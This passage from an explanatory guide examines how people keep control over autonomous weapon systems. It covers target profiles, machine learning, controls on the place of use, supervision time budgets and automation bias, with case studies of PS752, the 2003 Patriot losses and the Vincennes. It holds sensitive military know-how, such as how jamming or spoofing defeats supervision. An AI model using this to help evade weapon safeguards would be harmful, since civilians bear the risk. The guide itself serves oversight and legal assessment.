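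A target profile is only as reliable as the sensor readings that the weapon compares with it. The ICRC expects users to know how darkness, weather and enemy countermeasures affect their weapon's sensors. A profile that worked in summer daylight may perform worse in winter or through smoke. The ICRC's 2019 review describes an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made image-recognition software classify a 3-D printed turtle as a rifle. Recognition software has improved a great deal since then, but opponents in war have good reason to keep looking for such tricks.

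Complexity makes testing less informative. Adding sensors or more elaborate software may reduce some errors, but it also creates more situations in which the parts can interact unexpectedly. According to the 2019 review, testers cannot try every combination of inputs, or even know what share of the possible outputs they have covered. Simulations allow more tests, but their designers have to know which situations are critical. In a swarm, machines can interact to produce behaviour that no single machine showed in trials.

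If a weapon uses machine learning, its engineers may not be able to say which features its target profile relies on. In conventional software, an engineer writes the conditions for a match, but a system trained on examples develops its own model of a target. The 2019 review describes how software trained on pictures of cats on chairs might recognize cats only when they are on chairs, or classify a picture of a chair as a cat. Similarly, a weapon trained on images of tanks in the desert could rely on the sand to identify a tank.

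If a weapon's software stops learning before use, trial results apply to the same model that is used in the attack. In most civilian applications that the ICRC reviewed in 2019, developers ended training before deployment because continued learning led to more errors. When a weapon goes on learning after activation, the version that selects a target may differ from the version that passed the trials. The ICRC concludes that such a weapon would probably be indiscriminate by nature, which would make it unlawful everywhere. It also holds that states must carry out a new legal review when learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets, and nobody could complete that review in the middle of an attack.

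Moyes (2019), writing for Article 36, goes further and proposes a ban on systems whose target profiles come from machine learning if, as a result, commanders do not know what characteristics will trigger force. How many weapons this would cover depends on what counts as knowing. Many systems that use neural networks would be banned if commanders had to be able to list the features that trigger a match. More would be allowed if commanders only had to know from trials which objects the system matches and how often it is wrong.

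A trained model may tell a military truck from a civilian one better than any rule an engineer could write, and a lower error rate protects civilians, which supports the less demanding reading. But an error rate from trials applies only to conditions like those of the trials, and a commander who does not know which features the model uses has no good way to tell when conditions have become too different. A cautious assessor would accept machine learning in target selection only if the model cannot change during use, and would ask for trials in the mission's terrain and weather that include objects resembling the target. The assessor should also confirm that the version loaded on the weapon is the one that was tested.

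### Why limits on the weapon rarely suffice

Boulanin and colleagues doubt that limits on the weapon alone could ensure compliance with IHL in most combat, because the situation changes too much and the law requires people to make judgments in context. The limits are technical values that somebody chose beforehand, and "at best, they may supplement or support human judgement".

Suppose the drone is looking only for a military radar, has a narrow, well-tested target profile, and carries one small warhead. It is within its permitted area and hours, and all its fail-safes work. It finds the kind of radar its users wanted to destroy, but ten minutes earlier medics began treating wounded civilians beside the radar. The strike could be unlawful even though every limit on the weapon is in place. To prevent it, someone would have had to keep people away from the radar or notice them in time to call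 off the attack.

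## Checking the controls on the environment of use

Keeping people away from the radar would have changed the place of attack but not the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues call such measures controls on the environment of use. Armed forces already depend on them, and the ICRC gives the example of barriers around the area where an AWS is active.

### Choosing, clearing and watching the place

The simplest control is to use the weapon where civilians do not go. A commander might send the drone over a desert valley but not over a suburb. This requires no fence or cooperation, but the commander needs evidence that the area is free of civilians at the hours of the attack. A map that shows no buildings is weak evidence, because herders and displaced families do not appear on maps. Recent surveillance at the same time of day is better.

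Where civilians do come, users can try to keep them out. At sea and in the air, they can declare an exclusion zone, an area closed to civilian ships or aircraft while the weapon is active. On land, they can put up barriers and signs or warn people by loudspeaker. These measures can also keep friendly troops out of danger. Boulanin and colleagues want users to enforce an exclusion zone as well as declare it, because a declaration does not protect a crew who never heard it. The assessor should ask who would notice a ship entering the zone and how quickly someone could turn it back.

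A warning helps only people who receive it, understand it and are able to leave. IHL requires attackers to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. Commanders may be reluctant to give a warning because the enemy can hear it too, and a radar crew could then switch off their radar or move it. The ICRC's point that the law may require a commander to choose another weapon also applies if an AWS would rule out a warning that the other weapon would allow.

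Fences and patrols also require control of the ground. An army can fence its own base, but the drone's users cannot fence off an enemy radar. In an attack deep in enemy territory, users may be able to control the environment only by choosing the right place.

Users also have to keep their information about the area up to date. They can survey it beforehand and then monitor it through the weapon's sensors, other aircraft or observers on the ground. The ICRC expects them to collect and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. Monitoring protects people in the area only if users can then warn them away or stop the weapon.

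### Four properties of the place

Boulanin and colleagues name four properties of the environment that affect how much control users need and what kind is feasible. They provide no rating scale, so an assessor who rates a place "good" or "poor" should record the evidence behind each rating.

**Predictability** is how well users can foresee who and what will be in the area during the attack. It depends on the size of the area, the presence of civilians and civilian objects, and how the situation might change during that time. The assessor should ask who normally uses the place at that hour and what could bring others there. Useful evidence includes traffic counts from the same hours and season, and a comparison of earlier forecasts with what happened. The attack can also make a forecast wrong, for example by driving families onto a road that had been empty for weeks.

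**Observability** is how well users can examine the place in advance and keep track of it while the weapon operates. The assessor needs to know what could be there unseen by the users and how old their latest information is. In a trial, testers can send vehicles into the area unannounced and measure how long the users take to notice. Trees, roofs, darkness and broken communication links reduce observability. A place that is easy to observe, such as a busy square covered by a camera, can still be hard to predict.

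**Controllability** is how effectively users can keep civilians and civilian objects out of the area. Boulanin and colleagues also include the protection of combatants who are wounded or surrender during the attack. A fence doesn't protect them because they are already inside it. If the drone's first missile wounds a radar crew, those soldiers become protected while the drone is still searching for its next target, and medics may be on their way. The assessor should ask what users could do for people who become protected after the attack has begun. For civilians, the best evidence of controllability is the record of earlier closures, including how many people entered anyway.

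**Adversarial character** is how far an enemy can interfere with the users' controls. An enemy might remove warning signs, move a radar next to a clinic or jam the operator's link. The assessor can ask what the enemy would gain by defeating each measure and how hard that would be. Intelligence about the enemy's past conduct helps, as do exercises in which one team plays the enemy. After rating this property, the assessor should recheck the other three, because a road that guards can close in peacetime may be impossible to close under fire.

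Boulanin and colleagues give more weight to human supervision and limits on the weapon when users cannot predict, observe or control the environment of use well.

### Sea, air, open land and towns

Typical ratings differ between settings, although a particular mission may not fit the pattern.

| Setting | Predictability | Observability | Controllability | What an enemy might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
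| Open sea | Good away from shipping lanes and fishing grounds | Good on the surface, poor below it | Good if patrols can turn ships back | Disguise military vessels as civilian ones |
| Airspace | Good for scheduled flights | Good with working radar and identification signals | Good if an authority can close the airspace | Send false signals or fly close to civilian routes |
| Open land | Fair, but fighting can displace people quickly | Fair, depending on cover | Good around one's own base, poor in enemy territory | Place decoys or remove signs |
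| Towns | Poor | Poor, since people are inside buildings | Poor, since many residents cannot leave | Operate among civilians |

The sea and the air are open, and few people live there. Most civilian traffic has a crew with a radio, and an authority can often redirect it. These advantages are smaller near a harbour or an airport, where civilian traffic is dense and warning times are short.

Towns are a poor environment for AWS by every criterion. The ICRC points out that military and civilian people and objects are often intermingled in cities, and that damage to infrastructure there can have wide indirect effects. It wants a treaty to confine AWS to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Boulanin and colleagues are less absolute, holding that users cannot rely on planning assumptions alone where civilians are concentrated and would have to compensate with tighter limits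 on time and area, together with real-time supervision. In 2021, SIPRI asked states, among other questions, how far existing IHL limits where an AWS may be used.

The ICRC's rule is easier to check, because an assessor only has to establish whether civilians or their property are present. The 2020 approach could allow a defensive weapon to shoot down rockets over an inhabited town, since the weapon may protect the residents even though falling debris endangers them. For an offensive weapon that searches streets for targets, the ratings are so poor that control would depend almost entirely on the supervisor.

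### Counting each measure once

Boulanin and colleagues list limits on time and area under weapon parameters, but they also describe strict limits of this kind as a way to keep civilians out of the environment. They acknowledge the overlap. It matters little in a description, but on a checklist a single two-hour limit can be counted twice, making a plan appear to have two safeguards when it has one.

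One can prevent this by asking whether the measure changes what the weapon may do or what is present where it operates. Cutting the drone's patrol from six hours to two changes what the weapon may do, so it belongs under weapon parameters. A roadblock that stops traffic into the valley changes what is present, so it belongs under environment. Moving a patrol of the same size and length from a farmed valley to an empty one, or from noon to three in the morning, also belongs under environment.

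One order can contain both limits on the weapon and controls on the environment. Suppose a commander restricts the drone to 25 km² of a particular valley between 02:00 and 04:00. The assessor should enter the size of the area and the two-hour duration under weapon parameters. The claim that the valley is empty at that time belongs under environment only if someone has evidence for it. If nobody has checked, the order limits the weapon but includes no established control on the environment. In the exposure model, weapon limits reduce A and T, while keeping civilian look-alikes away reduces a.

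Surveillance by itself changes neither the weapon nor the environment where it is used. The assessor should therefore count it as part of the action it makes possible, such as sending a patrol boat to turn back a ship, and not as a separate safeguard.

### Landmines

Armies cannot supervise a mine after laying it, so they tried to control the environment around it. They put up warning signs and physical landmarks, and fenced off mined ground. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that these measures were ultimately ineffective at reducing the risks to civilians.

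States tried to make such precautions work through a 1980 protocol on mines, which they strengthened in 1996 with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long mines could stay active. An overwhelming majority of states found this insufficient for anti-personnel mines and agreed in 1997 on a treaty banning them. The ICRC credits that treaty with a vast decrease in mine victims, although some military powers have refused to give these weapons up.

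The four properties help explain why fencing is poorly suited to mines. A mine can remain dangerous for years, and nobody can predict who will cross the ground over that time. Once the front has moved, there may be no one left to watch the field or repair the fence, and people who need firewood or farmland have reason to go in.

This history is weaker evidence against barriers around a weapon that is active for an hour at a guarded base. Boulanin and colleagues note that armed forces still use controls on the environment with sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and autonomous air defences. The assessor should still check that any barrier will last as long as the weapon is active and that a named person is responsible for it throughout.

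### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

Around 02:00 on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that US forces were using. Iran expected a counterattack, so it put its air defences on high alert and stationed mobile missile units near Tehran's international airport. Flight 752 took off from the airport at 06:12 on a normal course. Less than three minutes later, an Iranian operator fired the first of two missiles at it. All 176 people on board died, according to *Air transportation safety investigation A20F0002* by Canada's independent Transportation Safety Board.

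A human operator launched the missiles, apparently mistaking the airliner for a hostile target, so this was not an attack by an AWS. The case is still relevant because closing the airspace protects airliners from an operator's mistake as well as from a badly chosen target profile.

The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) describes what happened to that protection. Iran's military had rated the risk of misidentifying flights leaving Tehran as low, and the authorities kept the airspace there open. They cleared traffic from four air routes in the west, nearer Iraq, but flight 752 was not due to use them. Canada's investigators found no official warning to airlines before the flight left. The only precaution that covered the flight was a rule that the military had to approve each departure before the crew started the engines, and it approved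 flight 752.

The investigators could not establish whether news of the approval reached the missile unit. They think the operator probably failed to align the unit correctly. Iran reported an error of 105 degrees, which would have made an aircraft coming from the airport in the south-east appear to come from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. According to Iran, the operator's message to his coordination centre did not get through, and he fired without permission.

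Canada lost 55 citizens, so it was not a neutral party, and its investigators acknowledged that only Iran had full access to the evidence, the crash site and the witnesses. But *Mistaken Identity* (Werfelman, 2021) reports that Iran's own accident investigators also concluded that an air-defence unit had misidentified the aircraft and that risk management had failed to protect the flight. The Government of Canada differs from Iran's investigators mainly in holding senior military and civilian decision-makers responsible as well as the operator.

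Nine other flights had left the airport safely that morning, eight of them after Iran launched its missiles at the bases. An assessor who looked only at that record might have concluded that the approval system worked. The assessor would have learned more by following one approval to the missile crew to see whether they received it. An AWS needs the same check. If planners enter a civilian flight or a hospital convoy in a database, someone should confirm that the entry reaches the weapon or a person who can stop it.

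Closing the airspace would have kept flight 752 away even with a misaligned radar, a failed message and an operator under pressure. Authorities may hesitate to close airspace because doing so disrupts travel and can reveal a coming operation. The Dutch Safety Board's *Safe flight routes* calls for earlier decisions to prohibit flights over conflict zones, citing flight 752 and Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a surface-to-air missile brought down over Ukraine in 2014.

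### Why a cleared area does not settle the legal questions

Boulanin and colleagues write that controls on the environment "do not discharge users of an AWS from their duty" to make the judgments that distinction, proportionality and precautions require. Clearing an area makes those judgments easier but does not replace them.

Distinction still applies because clearing an area does not turn whatever remains there into a target. A resident who stays behind after an evacuation order is still a civilian, and so is the crew of an airliner that strays into closed airspace. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. SIPRI also lists a rule against bombarding a town as if several clearly separate military objectives in it were one. Users who have ordered a town's evacuation must therefore still direct their attack at specific objectives within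 it.

Proportionality covers civilian property as well as people. Homes, clinics and waterworks remain after the residents leave, and their expected destruction counts as civilian harm. A strike inside the boundary may also cut the power to a hospital outside it. According to the ICRC, users must consider such indirect effects if they are reasonably foreseeable, with no fixed limit of time or distance. Users must also weigh all of this harm against the military advantage they expect, and closing a road does not help them estimate that advantage.

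Keeping civilians away is often a very good precaution, but the law requires users to take all feasible precautions. The ICRC argues that instructions given before an attack are not enough, because the duty to cancel or suspend the attack continues while it is under way. A commander who had the valley road closed at 06:00 still has to act if a guard reports at 09:00 that a bus full of workers has driven through.

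## Checking supervision and the ability to intervene

If a guard reports that a bus has entered the valley, the commander can act on the report only if someone can still stop the drone. The third type of measure, human–machine interaction, is meant to make such intervention possible. Boulanin and colleagues think IHL requires supervision in all but the most static and predictable situations. They also warn that people are naturally bad at supervising autonomous systems, so an assessor needs more evidence than the presence of a stop button.

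### Remote control and supervision

A remote-controlled weapon fires only when a person acts, while a supervised AWS fires unless a person stops it. Both can use the same screen and crew, but if the operator is distracted, overloaded or cut off, a remote-controlled drone fails to strike a target, while a supervised one goes ahead with the strike.

Boulanin and colleagues call these human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop measures. They list both authorizing and vetoing a strike among a supervisor's powers. This blurs the line between supervision and remote control, because under their own four types of target choice, a weapon that waits for real approval counts as remote-controlled. The assessor can tell the two apart by asking what the weapon does if the operator does nothing.

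A supervisor may also be able to intervene in some ways but not others. Active protection systems shoot down rockets and missiles that are about to hit a vehicle. The crew can switch the system off when people are standing nearby, but a rocket arrives too fast for anyone to veto a single shot. Robotic sentry guns detect a target by themselves and then, in current practice, pass control to a person who decides whether to fire. An assessor should therefore record separately whether the supervisor can stop one strike, end the mission and switch the weapon off.

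People generally perform better when actively doing something than when watching a machine do it. Boulanin and colleagues therefore suggest that keeping targeting under direct remote control may be preferable, except in narrow cases such as missile defence, where human reactions are too slow. Before checking how well someone can supervise the radar-hunting drone, the assessor can ask why the operator should only have a veto instead of approving each strike. There may be time for approval, because a radar usually stays in place for longer than an incoming missile takes to arrive.

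### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs a view of the target and its surroundings, an understanding of the weapon, a working link and enough time.

The view can be live video or a radar symbol that marks only where something is and how it is moving. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Ioana Puscas (2022), a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, explains what a good view has to achieve using a standard account of situation awareness. The account has three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The drone's supervisor has to see the bus, realize that it has stopped beside the radar, and foresee that it will still be there when the missile lands. A camera helps mainly with perception, and it may not show the bus at all if it is zoomed in on the radar.

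Supervisors have to be able to predict what the weapon will do, but they do not have to know how every part of it works. Boulanin and colleagues add that shallow knowledge becomes a problem when something breaks, because the operator cannot work out what the machine is doing or why. Engineers call this automation surprise, and it has contributed to many plane crashes. Evaluators can test operators' understanding by showing them a series of situations, asking what the weapon will do in each, and comparing their answers with what it does in trials.

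The communications link has to carry sensor data to the supervisor and commands back to the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues define latency as the delay between the user's decision and the weapon's execution of it, and report delays from milliseconds to minutes. Sensor data also take time to reach the supervisor, so testers should measure the delay in both directions, under the amount of traffic they expect in combat.

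In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, political scientists Bode and Watts (2021) add that operators must be able to scrutinize the machine's targeting decisions, as well as understand the system and the situation. To do this, operators need some information that does not come from the machine's own classification. If the software labels a signal "enemy radar" and the screen shows only that label, even an alert and well-trained supervisor has nothing to check it against.

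### A time budget

Simple arithmetic can show whether a supervisor could realistically veto a strike. Suppose, as an illustrative figure, that the drone warns its supervisor 10 seconds before it strikes.

| Step | Time used | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | – | 10 seconds |
| Link delay, both directions together | 2 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Understanding the situation | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
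| Deciding and pressing the control | 2 seconds | 1 second |

One second is left. If another drone sends a warning at the same moment, the supervisor needs 7 more seconds to understand it and act, or 16 seconds in total. That drone's strike goes ahead 6 seconds before the veto could arrive.

With these figures, the supervisor cannot handle both alerts in time if the second comes within 6 seconds of the first. If alerts arrive at random, at an average of one a minute, about 10% are followed by another within 6 seconds. At an average of one every ten seconds, the share is about 45%. Alerts also tend to bunch together in combat, because a single event, such as an enemy switching on all its radars, can trigger alerts from several drones at once.

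The budget is just as sensitive to the other figures. If a manufacturer's delay of 2 seconds covers only one direction, the round trip takes 4 seconds and the veto arrives a second late. An average can also hide slow responses. If the time people need to understand an alert is normally distributed with a mean of 5 seconds and a standard deviation of 2, about three alerts in ten would take more than 6 seconds and use up the spare second. The assessor should therefore ask how long the slowest 5% of responses took in trials, and whether the operators in those trials were tired and had other work to do.

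According to Bode and Watts, several close-in systems, which are the last line of defence for ships and bases, reportedly need around 6 seconds from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. The Russian S-400, a longer-range system, needs an estimated 9 to 10 seconds. These are reported capabilities, some of them from marketing material, and a crew may have been watching a target long before the system engages it. But if the first warning comes at detection, 6 seconds is less than the 9 seconds that the supervisor in the example needs.

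Users can sometimes give the supervisor more time to intervene. The drone could circle for 30 seconds after finding a radar, or a rule could stop a second drone from attacking while the supervisor is dealing with the first. A ship's crew under missile attack can't add such delays. In that situation, Boulanin and colleagues want stricter limits on the weapon and its surroundings to make up for the weaker supervision. The ICRC argues that the law may require a commander to choose a weapon that someone can still stop, and this point also applies to a choice between two AWS.

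### How many supervisors?

Boulanin and colleagues think one person cannot effectively monitor the weapon's targeting, its surroundings and its technical condition at the same time. They want several people with clearly separate roles, and they cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

Nh = Nv + Np + 1

The number of humans needed (Nh) is the number of vehicles (Nv) plus the number of payloads on those vehicles (Np), plus one safety officer. Four drones with one payload each need 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 people. Errors can go unnoticed if there are too few people, while having too many makes coordination inefficient and puts more operators at risk than necessary.

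The evidence that an AWS needs several overseers is less direct than Boulanin and colleagues suggest when they write that Murphy and Burke "demonstrated" it. The formula comes from a chapter in a 2010 book on military robots, and Murphy and Burke drew largely on field work with unarmed, remotely operated machines, such as the small ground robots and aircraft that rescue teams use after disasters. Those crews had to steer a machine, interpret its camera images and keep themselves safe, and one person struggled to do all three. This is good evidence for dividing the work, but little evidence of how many people it takes to veto strikes within ten seconds.

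It is also unclear what counts as a payload when the formula is applied to weapons. A drone with one camera and four missiles has one payload if only the camera counts, two if the missiles count together, and five if each missile counts separately. It would then need three, four or seven people, respectively.

The formula gives impractical numbers for swarms. A hundred drones with one payload each would need 201 people, although much of the appeal of a swarm is that a few people can direct many machines. The formula also does not account for how often the machines need attention. A hundred drones that together produce one alert an hour may be easier to supervise than four that produce ten a minute. Supervisors are more likely to control the drones in a swarm as a group, for instance by closing off part of the area or recalling every drone. An assessor should then check whether they can stop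 one bad strike without ending the whole attack, because supervisors who can only cancel everything will hesitate to intervene.

A unit also needs more people than are at the controls at any one time, because attention fades over a long watch. Staffing nine posts around the clock in eight-hour shifts requires 27 people, before allowing for breaks or illness.

### How supervisors fail

Boulanin and colleagues describe three main risks of supervision. The first is over-trust, or automation bias, in which people assume the machine is right and stop checking, especially when they have other tasks or several machines to watch. Puscas describes research on an "automation conundrum": the more reliable a system becomes, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and take over when it fails. An operator who has watched 500 correct identifications has little reason to expect the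 next one to be wrong. Trials with planted errors can measure over-trust, but the errors should be rare and unannounced, because people who expect a test every few minutes stay alert.

Under-trust is the opposite problem. After many false alarms or confusing displays, operators may ignore correct information or override the machine without good reason. Measures against one problem can worsen the other. If engineers make the drone send more warnings to keep its supervisor involved, many will be false alarms, and the supervisor may start to dismiss the warnings.

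The third risk is that a supervisor who has been out of the loop cannot catch up when something suddenly goes wrong. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot abruptly handed control to the pilots. An officer in charge of air defence units described the difficulty as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Puscas reviews research on cars that found a particularly dangerous zone between partial and high automation, where drivers crash because they overestimate how much the car is handling.

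Users can also shift responsibility for the consequences onto the machine, which Boulanin and colleagues call a "moral buffer". Someone who thinks of a strike as the computer's decision has less reason to question it. Puscas warns that if a system provided full explanations, the whole burden of an error might instead fall on the operator. A supervisor with only one second to intervene could be held responsible for a strike that nobody could have stopped, which is a reason to record the time budget before the attack.

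### Recent experiments on target identification

Experiments suggest that people often defer to machines in tasks like these. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. The participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its mark, said whether it showed enemies or civilians, and chose whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision in about two-thirds of cases. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to roughly 50%.

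Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft identification task, with advice from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more trusting without making them better at spotting errors.

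Both experiments used members of the public, not trained crews, and neither reproduced hours of uneventful watching. Some deference was also reasonable, because people unsure of what they saw have grounds to listen to an adviser they believe is competent. But in Holbrook and colleagues' experiment the advice was worthless, and most people still followed it. Operators who only glimpse a target are in a similar position, so a unit that relies on their veto should run the same kind of test on its own crews.

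### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The Patriot is a US ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Boulanin and colleagues attribute both losses to supervisors who had been out of the loop. Puscas emphasizes the confusing and sometimes wrong displays, the 10 seconds operators had to veto the computer's solution, and their lack of training for such a complex job.

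The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the first loss, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found additional causes. The Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class covered missiles from around the world and were much broader than the threat in Iraq required. The system also received no valid identification signal from the aircraft. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, but their training had focused on recognizing generic threats and had not prepared them to identify false alarms.

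The ten-second figure is therefore a poor guide to the Tornado case, and a longer warning might not have saved the aircraft. The Patriot crew needed a reason to doubt the classification, and neither their training nor their equipment gave them much of one. The error also stemmed from the weapon's broad target profile. A narrower profile might have excluded the Tornado before anyone had to consider a veto. An assessor who attributes the incident to human error would overlook the target profile, which is the easiest thing to change to prevent another such incident.

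### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and can guide missiles to them. Boulanin and colleagues present the case as a famous example of under-trust, in which operators ignore or override what a machine correctly reports. Puscas instead blames a poor interface and the crew's over-trust in Aegis, saying they failed to challenge its identification of the airliner as a fighter.

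The official US inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty in 1988, supports neither label well. It found that Aegis had worked as designed. The ship's recordings showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, while crew members told the captain that it was descending and identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. One operator had picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft still at the airport, because he had left his equipment pointed there. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the inquiry thought that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part.

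Neither under-trust nor over-trust describes the case well. Under-trust means that people discount a machine because they expect it to be wrong. The crew did fail to use correct information that was available, but the inquiry described them as misreading the data after forming a belief about the aircraft. Over-trust does not fit either, because the mistaken identification came from people. Puscas's point about the interface is better supported. The large screens in the control room did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and the inquiry recommended that the Navy look into adding this.

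The captain of the *Vincennes* had a little under four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, which is ample by the time-budget test. He gave the order himself, so the case is weak evidence about vetoes. It is still strong evidence that a person who makes the final decision can fail even when the machine's data are right. A suitable trial would give the crew a false first report and measure how long they take to correct it when their instruments contradict it.

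### A wider pattern in air defence

These incidents could be rare exceptions in a long record of safe use. Bode and Watts looked for a wider pattern by cataloguing 28 air defence systems from around the world and examining five failures: the Vincennes case, the two Patriot incidents, and the downings of Malaysia Airlines flight 17 and Ukraine International Airlines flight 752. They found that militaries place controls on the weapons and their environment, but that human–machine interaction has serious problems. As militaries automated more tasks, operators changed from active controllers into passive supervisors. Their role became "minimal but impossibly complex": they have little to do most of the time, but must then judge, within seconds, the output of a system they may not fully understand.

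Bode and Watts also argue that decades of such practice have created an unspoken norm that a reduced human role is appropriate. They therefore consider human–machine interaction the decisive part of human control. Under the 2020 framework, an assessor could find that an air defence system has the first two types of measure in place but almost nothing of the third, human–machine interaction.

The evidence is limited because the catalogue relies on public sources, manufacturers may exaggerate what their products can do, and the rules for the crews who operate them are usually secret. The five disasters show how supervision fails but not how often, because the study did not compare them with cases in which a crew correctly held fire. In the two most recent airliner cases, people also launched the missiles, so not all the failures were failures to use a veto. The response times are harder to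 dismiss because, whatever the accident rate, nobody can deliberate about a target they learned of only six seconds before they must respond.

### Does a human supervise every existing weapon?

Boulanin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "all existing AWS are operated under direct human supervision". On the same page of their report, they say that landmines are impossible to supervise and count them among the oldest autonomous weapons, so the claim cannot be right as it stands. They may have meant only more advanced systems. Even then, they describe most loitering munitions as "intended" to operate under supervision, which concerns their design rather than their actual use.

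The ICRC is more cautious. According to its 2026 paper, operators supervise "almost all" AWS in real time, but the paper's summary uses only the word "often", and the paper gives no count. It cites a 2015 working paper on operators' ability to intervene in close-in and active protection systems. It also lists sensor-fused munitions among existing AWS. These find their targets with built-in sensors after release, and users typically cannot recall them.

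Many defensive systems are normally supervised, but an assessor cannot presume that a particular weapon is, even if a brochure mentions an operator "on the loop". The useful evidence is a record of who was watching during a recent operation, what they could see, how many weapons each of them had to watch, and whether anyone ever used the veto.

### Training

Boulanin and colleagues draw their advice on training from John Hawley, a US Army specialist who studied the Patriot. He argues that without proper training, the operator is merely "a warm body" at the controls. Operators need to know how the weapon works where they will use it, what its limits are, when they can rely on it and when they have to look more closely. They also need continuing practice with unusual cases, because skills fade when a machine performs most of the task.

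Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Puscas adds that operators who move to a new system tend to carry over habits from the old one, so training has to teach them what the new system does by itself and where it is weakest. If the software changes, the crew may need retraining before they use the system again.

An attendance certificate is poor evidence of any of this. Exercise records are more useful if they show how recently the crew handled a failure, whether they had seen that failure before, and how many of them noticed it in time. Some people are better than others at staying vigilant, so units should select supervisors as well as train them, although errors will still increase with time on watch. Bode and Watts call stringent training a necessary condition for meaningful control but "not a panacea". If a weapon allows a supervisor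 only six seconds to intervene, training can't extend that time.

### Interface design

A good interface reduces the time a supervisor needs to understand what is happening. Boulanin and colleagues collect several recommendations from research on robots. The display should suit where the operator works and how experienced they are, help them grasp the overall situation, and indicate how accurate its information is likely to be. The operator should also be able to concentrate on the main task instead of steering. Puscas cites studies of reconnaissance drones in which operators wanted to "fly the camera". They cared about pointing it at the right place and would gladly leave the aircraft's movements to the software.

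Since 2012, US policy has required interfaces for these weapons to be readily understandable to trained operators, but Puscas reports that many experts think a simple display merely hides a system's complexity. For example, a screen with one green symbol is easy to read but doesn't show the supervisor that two sensors disagree.

Displaying the machine's uncertainty is a partial remedy. Studies have found that it can improve performance, including when people have to take over. But Puscas asks what an operator should do when told that something is a legitimate target with a probability of 87%. Even if the figure is accurate, about 13 in every 100 such objects are not legitimate targets, and the operator cannot tell from the figure which ones. The figure also does not account for civilians nearby. A more useful display might show conflicting evidence, for example that the signal matches a military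 radar but the location matches an airport.

Longer explanations take more time to read, and they can persuade an operator to accept a wrong answer. The time budget has only 1 second to spare, so an explanation that takes 4 seconds to read would exceed it by 3. Puscas also discusses ways to keep supervisors mentally involved, such as having them search for particular objects or look for anomalies. An expert she interviewed stressed that these tasks must be meaningful. Asking the drone's supervisor to look for civilians near each radar would be meaningful, because the weapon cannot judge whether civilians are present.

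### When an enemy jams the link

All of these measures depend on the supervisor being able to communicate with the weapon, which an enemy has good reason to prevent. Boulanin and colleagues expect users in contested areas to plan for jamming that makes both supervision and remote control impossible. They therefore give more weight to limits on the weapon, especially fail-safes and restrictions on the type of target.

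Jamming can prevent a supervisor from intervening in time even if it only partly disrupts the link. In the time budget, one extra second of delay removes the margin, and any more makes the veto too late. The video might also freeze while the control light stays green, so that the supervisor still sees an empty road after people or vehicles have entered it. Testers should degrade the link gradually, in each direction separately, and record when the operators notice.

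A weapon's behaviour after it loses its link to the operator depends on its design. Puscas refers to a US Air Force concept called flexible autonomy, in which control can shift to the machine when the operator loses the connection or has too little time. A drone built this way could be remote-controlled at take-off and become an AWS as soon as someone jams it. The opposite design requires regular permission from the operator and holds fire without it. If each permission lasts 60 seconds, the drone can keep attacking for up to a minute after the link fails. The assessor should find out which design the weapon uses and whether a user can change the setting before launch.

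Once the link is lost, the drone is still constrained by its target profile, time limit, boundary and number of missiles, although jamming of satellite navigation may make the boundary less reliable. Guards can still keep traffic out of the valley if they control the road, but they can no longer pass on a warning that would stop a strike. If jamming begins ten minutes into a six-hour patrol, the drone may operate for another five hours and fifty minutes on the judgments its users made before launch. The commander should approve such a patrol only if those judgments would justify it without supervision.

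## Choosing the combination of measures, with a worked assessment

A commander deciding on such a patrol has to judge supervision together with the limits on the drone and the controls on the valley. Boulanin and colleagues leave the choice of measures to case-by-case assessment, because the exercises at the 2019 workshop suggested that no single combination suits every situation.

The assessor starts with the weapon's type of target, effects, mobility, sensors and complexity, and how long it operates by itself. The assessor also considers how well users can predict, observe and control the place where it will be used, and how far an enemy can interfere there. The next step is to ask whether the people involved can exercise the control that this weapon needs in this place, given their abilities, their understanding of the weapon and how they divide the work. If a plan relies on a veto within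 five seconds and nobody in the unit can manage that, the assessor has to change the weapon's settings, the place or the plan.

The right combination can also change during a mission. A drone may need less supervision on the way to its search area than when it is armed and searching. Users can plan such changes in advance, but an enemy with a jammer can force one at a time they did not choose.

### Are all three types always necessary?

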